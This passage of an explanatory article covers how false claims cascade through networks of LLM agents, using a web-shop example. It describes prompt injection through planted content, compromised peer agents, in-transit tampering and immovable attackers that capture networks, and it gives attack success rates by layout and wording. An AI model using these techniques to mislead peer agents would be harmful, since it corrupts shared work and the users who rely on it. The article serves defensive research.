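# Trust, validation and quarantine as defences against cascading failures in AI agent networks

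## Agent networks and compromised peers

An agent network is a group of two or more AI agents that take one another's outputs as input. According to *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers usually build one so that each member reads less text than a single agent would, and so that they can specialise, audit or replace members separately. Unlike an agent working alone, a member of a network may accept a false claim from another agent and repeat it in its own messages, where further agents pick it up. A cascade occurs when such a fault spreads from agent to agent until it damages the result of the whole network.

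Suppose a web shop gives four agents the job of updating the software library it uses to take card payments. A planner splits up the work, a researcher finds out which version is safe, a coder installs that version and adapts the shop's program, and a reviewer checks the change before it goes live. Version 4.3 is safe and version 4.2 has a security hole, but the coder receives a message from the researcher recommending 4.2. The researcher is the coder's peer, meaning another agent in the same network whose messages the coder reads. Whether the shop ends up with the hole depends on what the coder does with the message, and then on whether the reviewer has any information from a source other than the researcher.

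### What an agent reads

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or a piece of a word) and appending it. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a system with such a model at its core. The model plans the steps, calls external tools such as a search engine or a command line, and decides whether the result needs more work. Most agents also have a memory. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short-term memory, which holds the running conversation and the task log, from long-term memory, which is often a database that software searches for passages relevant to the task.

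The model's context is everything it reads at a given step. The coder's context contains the developer's standing instructions, the planner's assignment, the researcher's findings, some program files and the output of the last test. Software labels these parts, but the labels are text too, and the model processes everything as one sequence.

Older software can separate data from instructions more firmly than a language model can. Databases receive commands in a language called SQL, and attackers once smuggled commands into fields meant for names or addresses. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the content of a field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent, since inside the model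 there is no "data" and no "instruction", only a next token to predict. Developers can lower the risk by training a model to favour instructions over data or by marking the data more clearly. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) mentions a further proposal, structured queries, which gives instructions and data separate channels. David C argues that such measures impose a distinction the technology lacks, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider can induce it to misuse. In the web shop, the coder can change the payment program and the researcher cannot, so anyone who can influence the researcher's wording has some chance of inducing the coder to misuse its privileges.

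*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) observes that traditional distributed systems rarely interpret arbitrary text from a peer as new policy, whereas an agent may do so with any message. A mail server, for example, stores or forwards the text it receives.

### Messages, shared memory and delegated tasks

In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of agent networks, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define a network by the interaction between agents. Four agents that run on the same model still form a network if the output of one can change what another does, but a planning step and a checking step inside a single agent do not.

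The simplest way for agents to interact is by sending messages. Many developers follow Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google published in April 2025 and that more than 150 organisations now support, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Each agent publishes a card, a file that describes its abilities and gives its address. Another agent sends it a message, the two exchange updates on the resulting task, and the first agent returns the finished work. The standard treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the sender learns nothing about its tools, memory, model or internal plan. If the shop's planner hires an outside researcher, it has little information beyond the returned text.

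Shared memory lets one agent influence another without any direct exchange. The researcher writes "4.2 is the safe version" into a common project file, and the coder, or a different coder a month later, reads it there. Yang and colleagues include summaries, plans, histories and finished documents among the things that carry influence this way, and point out that stored text can revive an old influence long after the original exchange has ended. Yu and colleagues note that deliberately poisoned memory may likewise keep misleading an agent until someone detects and removes it.

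An agent that delegates a task often passes on permission to act as well. In Ghumare's sample code, the delegating program gives its request the role "user", the label that chat systems attach to what a person types. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), agents lower in a hierarchy execute the instructions of the agent above them without independently verifying them. Lupinacci and colleagues tested eighteen models dating from July 2025 or earlier, and all of them carried out a harmful command when a peer asked for it. Three of these had refused the command when it came from a document, and one of the three had also refused it from the user. A model counted as vulnerable if it complied once in up to eighteen trials, and the receiving agent's instructions described it as an agent that others invoke to complete operations. Permissions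 also made a difference. Three of the models did not carry out the command for a peer when the researchers gave them a tool that could only test a network connection, but all three did when given a more versatile tool.

### Chain, star and mesh

The layout of a network determines which agents read each other's messages. In a chain, the planner writes to the researcher, the researcher to the coder, and the coder to the reviewer. The reviewer sees only the finished change and any reasons the coder includes in its message, so a false recommendation can reach the end of the chain without any trace of its origin.

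In a star network, a central agent, the hub, talks to all the others, and these leaves talk only to the hub. With the planner as hub, the researcher's claim reaches the coder only if the planner passes it on. The planner is therefore a natural place to stop a false claim, but a compromised planner can reach all three leaves in one step. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's messages. The researcher's recommendation reaches them all at once, but the reviewer can also read the researcher's own words and compare them with the library's release notes.

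A chain or a star of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, and a full mesh has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For the web shop's four agents, that is three links against six. For twenty agents, it is 19 against 190, so a defence that inspects every link has ten times as many to inspect in the mesh. Shared memory adds routes that a diagram of messages does not show, because two agents without a link may still read the same file.

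It is too early to say which of these layouts is safest. Yang and colleagues warn that changing the layout often changes several other things too, such as who shares memory and who holds permissions. They recommend that experimenters vary one of these at a time where possible. They add that the same architecture may raise the risk with one set of models and roles and lower it with another.

### Four sources of a bad message

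The sentence "use version 4.2" can reach the coder in four ways, and it looks the same each time.

The researcher may have made an honest error, such as misreading the release notes. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, notes that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so even an agent nobody has attacked is an unreliable source on its own work. Omissions are another kind of honest error. Chen and colleagues cite Li and Wang, who found on a benchmark of financial rules that the weakening of policy facts rose from 0% when a single agent did the whole job to 85% when an orchestrator (an agent in the planner's position) passed work to subagents.

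The researcher agent may instead be honest but relay outside content that someone has planted. David C's example is a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the application. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls an agent in this position "honest but vulnerable" because it does not set out to violate the user's goals but may mistake planted content for an instruction. Yang and colleagues describe cases in which such content passes through trusted agents to a coder or e-mail agent with real privileges. Each step can look valid by itself, and the violation is visible only to someone who follows the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and which other claims it rests on.

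The researcher may also be a compromised agent, one that an attacker controls or whose instructions, memory or tools an attacker has tampered with. A planted web page misleads the researcher only when the researcher reads it, but a compromised researcher can recommend 4.2 every time and make up reasons if the coder asks for them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that the attacker doesn't need access to the communication links between agents, because the compromised agent sends its messages through the normal interface.

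Finally, the researcher may have written "4.3" but something between the two agents changed it. Yang and colleagues list several studies in which an attacker intercepts or rewrites messages without tampering with the models at either end.

In all four cases, the danger to the network begins when the coder adopts the claim, meaning that it uses the claim as a premise or conclusion. The coder does no harm by quoting the recommendation in order to reject it, but if it installs 4.2 because of the message, it becomes an infected agent. It is still honest, but its reports to the reviewer now rest on a false claim.

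### What authentication can catch

Authentication establishes who sent a message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common methods. An identity provider can issue each agent a signed token with its name and an expiry date. Mutual TLS, a variant of the encryption that protects web traffic, makes both ends of a connection prove their identity. A digital signature travels with the message. The sender's software computes it from the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. Mutual TLS covers only the connection between two services, so a message that passes through a relay, queue or log needs a signature. Without any of these methods, a sender's name proves very little. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes interfaces that take the name from an ordinary text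 field, where a compromised agent can enter a trusted peer's name.

Signatures work against tampering in transit. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, an orchestrator turned a user's request into a list of requirements, software signed the list, and other agents worked from it. When a relay altered a requirement on the way, networks with unsigned lists committed decisions that violated the request 79.2% of the time, while networks with signed lists never did. This result follows from the cryptography. The trials that placed one hostile line before the signing step were more informative. The share of violating decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b, and in every such case the list was already wrong when the software signed it. The tasks were synthetic and the models small, so the exact rates may not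 carry over to other networks, but signing protects a list only from later changes, whatever the task or model.

Signatures also miss most honest errors. They do catch a loss that would otherwise go unnoticed when an uncompromised relay shortens a signed message, because the check fails and the work stops. But if the researcher misreads the release notes and signs a message based on that misreading, the signature is still valid.

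Authentication is weakest against a compromised agent, which can sign false claims with a genuine key. Ghosh tested 712 false messages of 16 kinds on models of six deployed protocols, several of which rely on signatures, and the protocols accepted between 504 and all 712. Ghosh built this collection to test a rival design, so the mix of falsehoods may favour that design, but other work supports the basic point. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a fixed program in front of a protected tool to require a valid proof for each claim. When the proof was invalid, two models still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, and the program blocked all of these requests. However, a false claim could pass if a compromised signer supplied a valid proof. Ghumare makes a similar point about A2A's signed cards, where a valid signature shows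 that nobody has altered the card but not whether its owner should be given the work.

Authentication is still worth having because it supports the other defences. A network can hardly track the researcher's reliability, or cut the researcher off, if any other agent can write under the researcher's name.

Those other defences can act at four points. The network can adjust the weight given to a peer, for instance with a trust weight, a number that sets how much the researcher's messages influence the coder. It can check the message, either with ordinary software or with a validator agent that examines what other agents send. In the web shop, checking the release notes would be enough. It can isolate the source by holding back the researcher's messages or cutting its links. And it can repair what the source left behind, which for the shop means removing 4.2 from the payment program, the project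 file and any later work that relied on it. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have studied this recovery far less than they have studied the spread.

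## When one false message becomes a cascade

The researcher's mistake remains a local error if the web shop's coder looks up the release notes and installs version 4.3, but it becomes a cascade if the coder installs 4.2 and the reviewer approves the change. Measuring the difference requires a rule for deciding when an agent has relied on a claim and a way to count the agents that have.

### Adoption, coverage and false consensus

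In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) follow a single "atomic falsehood" through a network. An atomic falsehood is the smallest statement that is wrong by the standards of the task. It may contradict the facts, as "version 4.2 is safe" does, or misrepresent what an agent received, for instance if the coder writes that the planner asked for 4.2 when the planner asked for the safe version.

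An agent adopts the false claim when its output states it, logically implies it or depends on it. The output depends on the claim if the agent's conclusion or action would no longer hold were the claim deleted from its context or replaced by its opposite. A coder that installs 4.2 has therefore adopted the claim even if its message never mentions it. Quoting the claim to reject it does not count as adoption.

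In symbols, *Xᵢ*(*t*) is 1 if agent *i* has adopted the claim in round *t*, and 0 otherwise. The average of *Xᵢ*(*t*) over many runs is the agent's adoption probability, *sᵢ*(*t*). Coverage is the mean of these probabilities over all *n* agents:

*S*(*t*) = (*s*₁(*t*) + *s*₂(*t*) + … + *sₙ*(*t*)) / *n*

In a single run, coverage is the share of agents that have adopted the claim. If the researcher and the coder have adopted it and the planner and the reviewer have not, coverage is 50%. A network reaches false consensus when coverage rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a chosen number of rounds. The waiting period rules out cases in which several agents adopt a claim but soon drop it.

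Damage depends on more than coverage. The shop is still safe with three of the four agents convinced of 4.2 if the reviewer blocks the change. But if the reviewer never checks the change, the shop gets the hole even when only two agents are convinced.

### Shared mistakes without spread

Coverage also doesn't show how the agents came to hold the claim. Several may have made the same mistake independently, as language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and two models with no publicly known relationship did so 99.87% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. So the shop's researcher and reviewer might both misread the same release notes and settle on 4.2 without communicating. Cutting the link between them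 would not help in that case.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors either into an input shared by all the agents or into a single agent's input, using three Qwen models in six kinds of network. Averaged over the six networks, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when every agent received the error and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. Someone who saw only the wrong final answers could easily mistake the larger effect for errors spreading from agent to agent.

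The same ambiguity arises outside the laboratory. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) discusses reports that OpenAI agents with separate tasks had gathered on an unauthorised message board, where investigators counted roughly 1,200 participants. The agents may have passed the board's location to each other through an unnoticed channel, found it independently, or received the same hint in their inputs. Their convergence alone does not show which of these happened.

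Wu and colleagues tested one step of the supposed cascade. In 20 scenarios, four model set-ups took a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of normal tasks. The rate was 40 to 95% when the researchers gave them unfinished work that was already heading for such an action. This was 5 to 45 points higher than when the researchers simply asked for the harmful result. An agent that rarely starts a harmful plan may therefore still continue one. The researchers supplied the unfinished work themselves and did not observe a cascade.

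### What conversation adds

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, isolated the effect of agents talking to each other by comparing debates with a baseline in which the agents never communicated. They set up debates between three honest agents and gave one, two or all three of them a false passage relevant to the question. In the baseline, they gave the same passage to the same number of copies of the model and combined all three answers by majority vote.

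With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral judgements it was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 points when the debaters voted at the end. Debate can look robust here only because the two agents without the false passage outnumber the one that has it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate often helped, by up to 24 points when the debaters voted and up to 29 when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's.

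The study also measured an adoption rate, defined more narrowly than above as the probability that an uninformed agent that disagreed with a source in one turn holds that source's answer in the next. By this measure, misinformed agents were no more persuasive than other dissenters, but they dissented more often. They disagreed with a given peer in 50 to 93% of cases, compared with 7 to 39% for uninformed agents. Peers took up the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in 0 to 17% when it spoke first.

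The persuasiveness result is partly explained by the fact that an uninformed dissenter usually holds the right answer and so has the better case. The debates also used only passages that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer. On the two tasks with two possible answers, these passages misled a single agent three to seven times as much as the other passages did, so typical misinformation would probably do less harm.

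### From epidemics to agent networks

Researchers have borrowed models from epidemiology to predict whether a claim will spread. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents that could read images and that chatted in random pairs. A manipulated image in one agent's memory reached nearly all of the million within 27 to 31 rounds. They also worked out that such an outbreak must die away when the probability of passing the image on in a chat is at most twice the probability of recovering in a round. The factor of two appears because only the agent asking the questions could infect its partner, and an agent asks in half of its chats on average.

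Later that year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) did the same with text that copies itself from one agent's output into the next. The text infected a population of ten agents in 4.7 turns and a population of twenty in 6.3. It spread quickly at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained. When the agents' memories gave the text no special priority, the infection soon disappeared.

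In later work on self-spreading attacks, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports spread over several hops in three open-source agent frameworks under controlled conditions. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an outbreak far above the epidemic threshold, but the projection comes from a formula that treats all agents as equally connected, not from an observed outbreak.

Random pairing and equal connection describe the web shop badly, since its coder reads the same few peers every time. The model of Xie and colleagues keeps the layout and has three ingredients. The transmission probability *β* is the chance that one adopting agent's output leads a given reader to adopt the claim in the next round. The recovery rate *δ* is the chance that an adopting agent gives the claim up in a round, whether through self-correction, forgetting or an outside check. The layout matrix *A* is a table of zeros and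 ones in which the entry *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*. An agent's adoption probability then changes from round to round as follows:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) *fᵢ*(*t*)

*fᵢ*(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β aᵢⱼ sⱼ*(*t*))

The first term is the chance that the agent had already adopted the claim and keeps it, and the second is the chance that it had not and adopts it now. The model calculates *fᵢ* by multiplying the chances that each peer fails to pass the claim on and subtracting the product from 1. If *β* is 0.37 and the coder reads two peers that have both adopted the claim, the chance that neither passes it on is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40, so the coder adopts it with probability of about 0.60. This calculation treats the two messages as independent, even if one peer copied the other.

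While only a few agents have adopted the claim, products of small probabilities hardly matter, and the equations reduce to a linear rule:

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − *δ*) *I* + *β A*) **s**(*t*)

Here **s** is the list of all adoption probabilities and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. Applying the rule over and over eventually multiplies the list by a constant factor each round, provided the layout lets claims circulate. That factor is 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*), where *ρ*(*A*) is the spectral radius of the layout matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The claim grows if the factor exceeds 1, which is the same as

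*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

In a full mesh of *n* agents, the spectral radius is *n* − 1 because each agent reads *n* − 1 others. In a star with two-way links, it is √(*n* − 1). *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also uses a spectral radius to separate decay from growth.

### Five agents in a mesh

A mesh of five agents has a spectral radius of 4. Xie and colleagues fitted their model to such a mesh and obtained a transmission probability of 0.37 and a recovery rate of 0.025. The left side of the condition is then 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 59 times the recovery rate. The growth factor is 2.455, so the claim's reach more than doubles each round at first.

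If a filter stops 90% of transmissions, the transmission probability drops to 0.037 and the left side to 0.148, which is still almost six times the recovery rate. Growth continues at about 12% a round. It would end if the agents recovered at a rate above 0.148, if the filter stopped more than 98.3% of transmissions, or if recovery and filtering both improved moderately.

The filter is still worth having, because many tasks end before slow growth does much harm. If one agent starts with the claim, the full equations give 92% coverage after three rounds without the filter and 28% with it. In one fitted example, the claim-checking layer that Xie and colleagues propose lowered the transmission probability in a mesh from 0.26 to 0.05. The fitted recovery rate was zero, so the network stayed above the threshold, but coverage ended at 8% or 17%, depending on the setting, compared with 76% without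 the layer.

The fitted values of 0.37 and 0.025 deserve some caution. The researchers in that experiment planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected when its output contained the exact word, so they measured repetition rather than adoption. When they later fitted the model to logs of actual attacks, the transmission probability for the mesh framework AutoGen was almost the same, at 0.363, but the model's typical error rose from about 4 percentage points of coverage to about 17.

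Xie and colleagues intend *β* to capture how susceptible the agents are, leaving the effect of the layout to the matrix. But the same codeword experiment gave a *β* of 0.37 in the mesh, 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the chain. *β* evidently includes part of the layout's effect, so a value fitted in one layout shouldn't be used for another. The researchers call the criterion a heuristic useful for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

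### Links, exposure and accuracy

The spectral radius of a mesh grows with the number of agents, but extra links do not always increase the danger. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) show in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* that the effect depends on how influence is distributed across links. If every link carries the same amount of influence, extra links raise the growth factor. If each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, the threshold is the same at any density.

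They tested the first case with six copies of grok-4.3. One agent started with a false answer, and two, four or five peers read each agent's messages. The average number of peers that adopted the answer directly rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and 1.67, while the share of exposed peers that did so stayed at one third. As in the debates of Becker and colleagues, the false answer spread further because more peers saw it, while individual messages became no more convincing. However, the experiment is weak evidence of how gullible the model is, because the prompts displayed a reliability score for each source and grok-4.3 followed the scores in all 420 decisions.

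Removing links can also make agents less accurate, because they use their peers to correct their own mistakes. In an example by Niu and colleagues, 32 agents each receive a signal that is right 65% of the time, and each decides by majority vote among itself and the peers it reads. To be right 90% of the time, an agent must read at least 16 others. At the level of exposure assumed in the example, a network that dense stays below the growth threshold only if agents adopt fewer than 52% of the false claims they encounter. The calculation assumes independent errors, but models often agree on wrong answers, which suggests that real agents would gain less from each extra peer. In experiments reported in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues traced correct and wrong outputs through networks of different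 densities and found that moderately sparse ones usually performed best.

The threshold is also less sharp in small networks, where chance has a large effect on whether a claim spreads. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven adopted the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when the expected number of new adopters per adopter was 0.64, well below the critical value of 1, and in only 19.6% when it was 1.20.

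### The one-way chain

The growth condition is useless for a one-way chain, where nothing an agent sends can come back to it. The layout matrix of such a chain has a spectral radius of zero, so *βρ*(*A*) > *δ* is always false and the chain is classed as safe however readily the agents believe each other.

Xie and colleagues built their chain this way, with five agents and four forward links. The fitted transmission probability was 0.92 and the recovery rate 0.005, so the condition becomes 0 > 0.005, which is false, yet coverage reached 92%. The condition tests whether a claim can keep growing by circulating, but a claim can reach the end of a chain by passing each agent once. Niu and colleagues state that their own threshold holds only if every agent can reach every other along the links.

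The model's good fit to the chain is also weak support. The fitting procedure gave every agent the same starting probability, equal to the coverage observed after the first round. It did not start from one infected agent at the head of the chain, which is the case a defender cares about.

For a chain, it is better to add up the effects along all the paths. Yu, Lu and colleagues do this in a model that measures how strongly each agent passes on a disturbance, then sums the effects over paths of every length, from zero to the longest. Their predictions of how strongly different set-ups would react had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured reactions, against 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the paths. If each agent in Xie and colleagues' chain had a single chance to pass the codeword on, the expected number of infected agents would be 1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴,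 or about 4.3 out of five. This is 85% coverage, fairly close to the 92% observed over five rounds.

The same calculation shows that a filter can be more effective in a chain than in a mesh. Without a filter, the claim reaches the last agent with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%. If a filter at each of the four handoffs independently stops 90% of transmissions, the probability falls below 0.01%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a filter that misses a claim at the first handoff may well miss it at the next three. If the filters always miss the same tenth of claims, about 7% of claims still reach the last agent.

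### Six frameworks

Xie and colleagues next looked at networks that developers use, built with six popular software frameworks. They added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to the standing instructions of the agent that first receives work, then counted the agents that relied on the notice.

| Framework | Layout | Agents | Final infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
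| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

In the chains, the notice spread one agent at a time. In the stars, coverage jumped as soon as the hub adopted the notice, and in the meshes every agent had it within three steps. All six networks included an agent in a reviewing role, but this gave little protection. Some reviewers were poorly placed to object. In CrewAI, for instance, the reviewer responded to the manager's instructions and did not read the other workers' messages directly.

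These networks are small, and the notice had a large advantage because it was placed in an agent's standing instructions, which an agent normally treats as coming from its developer. When a false claim instead arrived as an ordinary, plainly worded message, it almost never reached the final result, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. More persuasive wording raised the attack success rate (the share of tasks with an infected final result) to between 85 and 100% in most cases. CrewAI was the exception, at 32 to 52%, although it has the same star layout as LangGraph, where the rate was 98 to 100%. The wording of a claim and the details of a framework can therefore matter as much as the shape of the network.

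### Hubs and leaves

In a star network, the infection rate depends heavily on where the claim starts. When Xie and colleagues planted it in the hub, the rate was 100% in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When they planted it in a leaf, which sends messages only to the hub, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If these rates are shares of agents, as in the table, then in many runs even the leaf can't have used the claim, because one adopting leaf among four agents would give a rate of 25%.

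The spread model correctly predicts that a claim has an early advantage if it starts at the hub rather than at a leaf, but it underestimates the size of that advantage. For a star of four agents, it predicts a ratio of √3, or about 1.7, while the measured ratios were 10.3 for LangGraph and 6.3 for CrewAI. One likely reason is that the model uses the same transmission probability in both directions, whereas real leaves tend to obey the hub and real hubs can disregard a leaf. In the web shop, a false version number would probably go straight into the program if it came from the planner, but might not if it came from the researcher.

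*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) supports the ranking with a different measure, the share of agents needed to overturn a convention that the rest had already settled on. In all conditions, that share was lowest or tied for lowest when the dissenting minority were hubs, and highest or tied for highest when they were the least connected agents.

### The rising cost of late correction

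As a false claim spreads, agents also produce more work that depends on it. Xie and colleagues corrected an error at different steps of a workflow and counted the "polluted rounds", the rounds of output already based on the error. On average, they found 1.0 polluted rounds when they corrected it at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The count is bound to rise as long as agents keep building on the error, so it mainly shows how fast the clean-up grows. It doesn't show whether a late correction is more likely to fail.

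Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give reason to expect that late errors are at least harder to find. They planted false figures at the first stage of a sequential pipeline and followed them as later agents turned them into calculations, then prose, then approved conclusions. The probability that an error escaped was 24.6% at the first handoff and 48.3% at the second. In the web shop, "4.2 is safe" is easy to compare with the release notes on the day the researcher writes it. A week later, the claim may remain only as a version number in a settings file, a set of tests written to pass with 4.2, and a line in the reviewer's report that all dependencies are up to date.

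## How readily agents should accept what peers say

The more weight an agent gives to what its peers say, the more easily they can mislead or correct it. If the web shop's coder ignored everything its peers wrote, the researcher could never lead it to install version 4.2, but the coder would also ignore the reviewer when the reviewer was right.

### Belief as a weighted average

The spread models above treat an agent as having adopted a claim or not. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which its two inventors published in 1990 to describe opinion change in human groups, works with degrees of belief instead. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to networks of language-model agents. In each round, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of its prior belief (the one it held before hearing from anyone), its current belief, and the current beliefs of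 its peers:

*bᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *γᵢ pᵢ* + (1 − *γᵢ*) *αᵢ bᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *γᵢ*)(1 − *αᵢ*) ∑ⱼ *wᵢⱼ bⱼ*(*t*)

Here *bᵢ*(*t*) is agent *i*'s belief in round *t* and *pᵢ* is its prior. The stubbornness *γᵢ* is the weight of the prior. The resistance to peers, *αᵢ*, is the part of the remaining weight that stays with the current belief. The trust weights *wᵢⱼ* divide the rest among the peers that the agent reads and add up to 1.

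Suppose the coder gives 10% of the weight to its prior, 50% to its current belief and 40% to its peers (*γ* = 0.1, *α* ≈ 0.56). The coder and the planner both start out 10% confident that 4.2 is the safe version, while the researcher is certain of it. If the coder trusts both peers equally, their average confidence is 55%, and the coder's next belief is 0.1 × 10% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.4 × 55%, or 28%. If neither peer changes its mind, the coder's belief keeps rising and settles at 46%.

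Once the belief has settled, the weight on the current belief no longer matters, and the outcome depends only on the 40% for peers against the 10% for the prior. Peers therefore have four fifths of the lasting influence. Abedini and colleagues call this fraction the effective peer pull, *ψ*:

*ψ* = (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) / (1 − (1 − *γ*) *α*)

An agent with a lower peer pull (the weight it gives to its peers' views) is better protected against bad peers but gets less help from good ones. If an agent is certain of a wrong answer while all its peers firmly hold the right one, a peer pull of 0.8 reduces its confidence in the wrong answer to 20%, while a peer pull of 0.4 reduces it only to 60%.

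### How one immovable agent captures the rest

Abedini and colleagues use a known result about the model to show that a single agent can take over a whole network. The result needs four premises:

1. The honest agents feel no pull towards their priors (*γ* = 0).
2. Each honest agent gives at least some weight to its peers (*α* < 1).
3. Exactly one agent never changes its belief (*α* = 1).
4. Every honest agent reads that agent, either directly or through a chain of other peers.

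Capture follows because the distance between each honest agent's belief and the immovable agent's shrinks towards zero. By the first two premises, an agent's next distance is at most an average of its own distance and those of its peers, so no agent can move further away than the most distant one already was. The immovable agent's distance is always zero, so any agent that reads it ends up closer than the most distant agent was. In the next round, that agent's readers average in its smaller distance, and by the fourth premise this effect eventually reaches everyone. The largest distance has then shrunk by some fraction, and it does so again over every further period of the same length. All the honest agents therefore end up with the immovable agent's belief, however many they are and whatever they believed at the start.

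The immovable agent can win over the others without a good record or a high trust weight, because its weight affects only how fast they move towards its belief. Suppose the honest agents in a mesh start in agreement and split their weight evenly between their own belief and their peers'. If the immovable agent has a trust weight of 0.2, they move 10% of the remaining distance towards its belief each round, or 65% of the original distance over ten rounds. With a trust weight of 0.02, they move 1% per round and just under 10% over ten. A low weight therefore still helps if the discussion is short.

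Agents without priors can also go wrong even when none of them is compromised. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), each of four models distorted the strength of opinions in its own way when agents passed them on. Groups that simply averaged their opinions compounded lopsided distortions into a confident but wrong consensus, while groups anchored to their priors stayed close to the correct value.

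### The attacker's share by position

The first premise is the least realistic, since language models bring knowledge from their training and follow their developers' instructions. Once the honest agents have some stubbornness, an immovable attacker controls only part of the outcome. Abedini and colleagues define the outcome as the average final belief of all *N* agents, and the attacker's share as the part of that average that comes from the attacker's own prior. If *w* is the trust weight that honest agents give the attacker, the shares are:

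- Hub: 1/*N* + (*N* − 1)*ψ* / *N*
- Mesh: 1/*N* + (*N* − 1)*wψ* / (*N*(1 − *ψ*(1 − *w*)))
- Leaf: 1/*N* + *wψ*(1 + (*N* − 2)*ψ*) / (*N*(1 − *ψ*²(1 − *w*)))

The 1/*N* in each formula is the attacker's own belief, which counts towards the average like any other.

In an example mesh of six agents with a peer pull of 0.8, one attacker holds a belief of 1 and the five honest agents have priors of 0. Every agent trusts its five peers equally, so the attacker's trust weight *w* is 0.2. Each honest agent settles at a belief *h* that is 0.8 times what it hears, and what it hears is one fifth attacker and four fifths other honest agents. So *h* = 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8*h*), which gives *h* ≈ 0.44. The average belief over all six agents is (1 + 5 × 0.44)/6, or about 54%. Lowering *w* to 0.02 reduces *h* to 0.07 and the average to 23%.

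| Attacker's position | Share of outcome, weight 0.2 | Share of outcome, weight 0.02 | Mean pull on honest agents, weight 0.2 | Mean pull on honest agents, weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 83% | 83% | 80% | 80% |
| Mesh | 54% | 23% | 44% | 7% |
| Leaf | 40% | 20% | 28% | 4% |

The last two columns exclude the attacker's own sixth of the average, so they show the benefit of distrust more clearly. In the mesh, cutting the weight to a tenth reduces the attacker's influence on the honest agents from 44% to 7%.

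When the compromised agent is the hub of a star network, the trust weight has no effect. Trust weights divide an agent's attention among its peers, and a leaf's only peer is the hub, so the hub gets all of that attention however little the leaf trusts it. Adding agents hardly helps either. With twenty agents and equal trust, the attacker's share drops to 22% in a mesh but only to 81% at the hub of a star. Lowering the leaves' peer pull does help, but in a six-agent star, a compromised hub controls more than half of the outcome whenever that pull is above 0.4.

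### Six models in ten-round discussions

Abedini and colleagues then tested these predictions on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. The agents discussed 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. Each agent first answered alone, then spent ten rounds reading its peers' answers and revising its own. Every answer gave a probability for each of five options. The researchers told one agent to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. They kept only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker, and defined the attack success rate as the share of honest agents' answers that started right and ended wrong.

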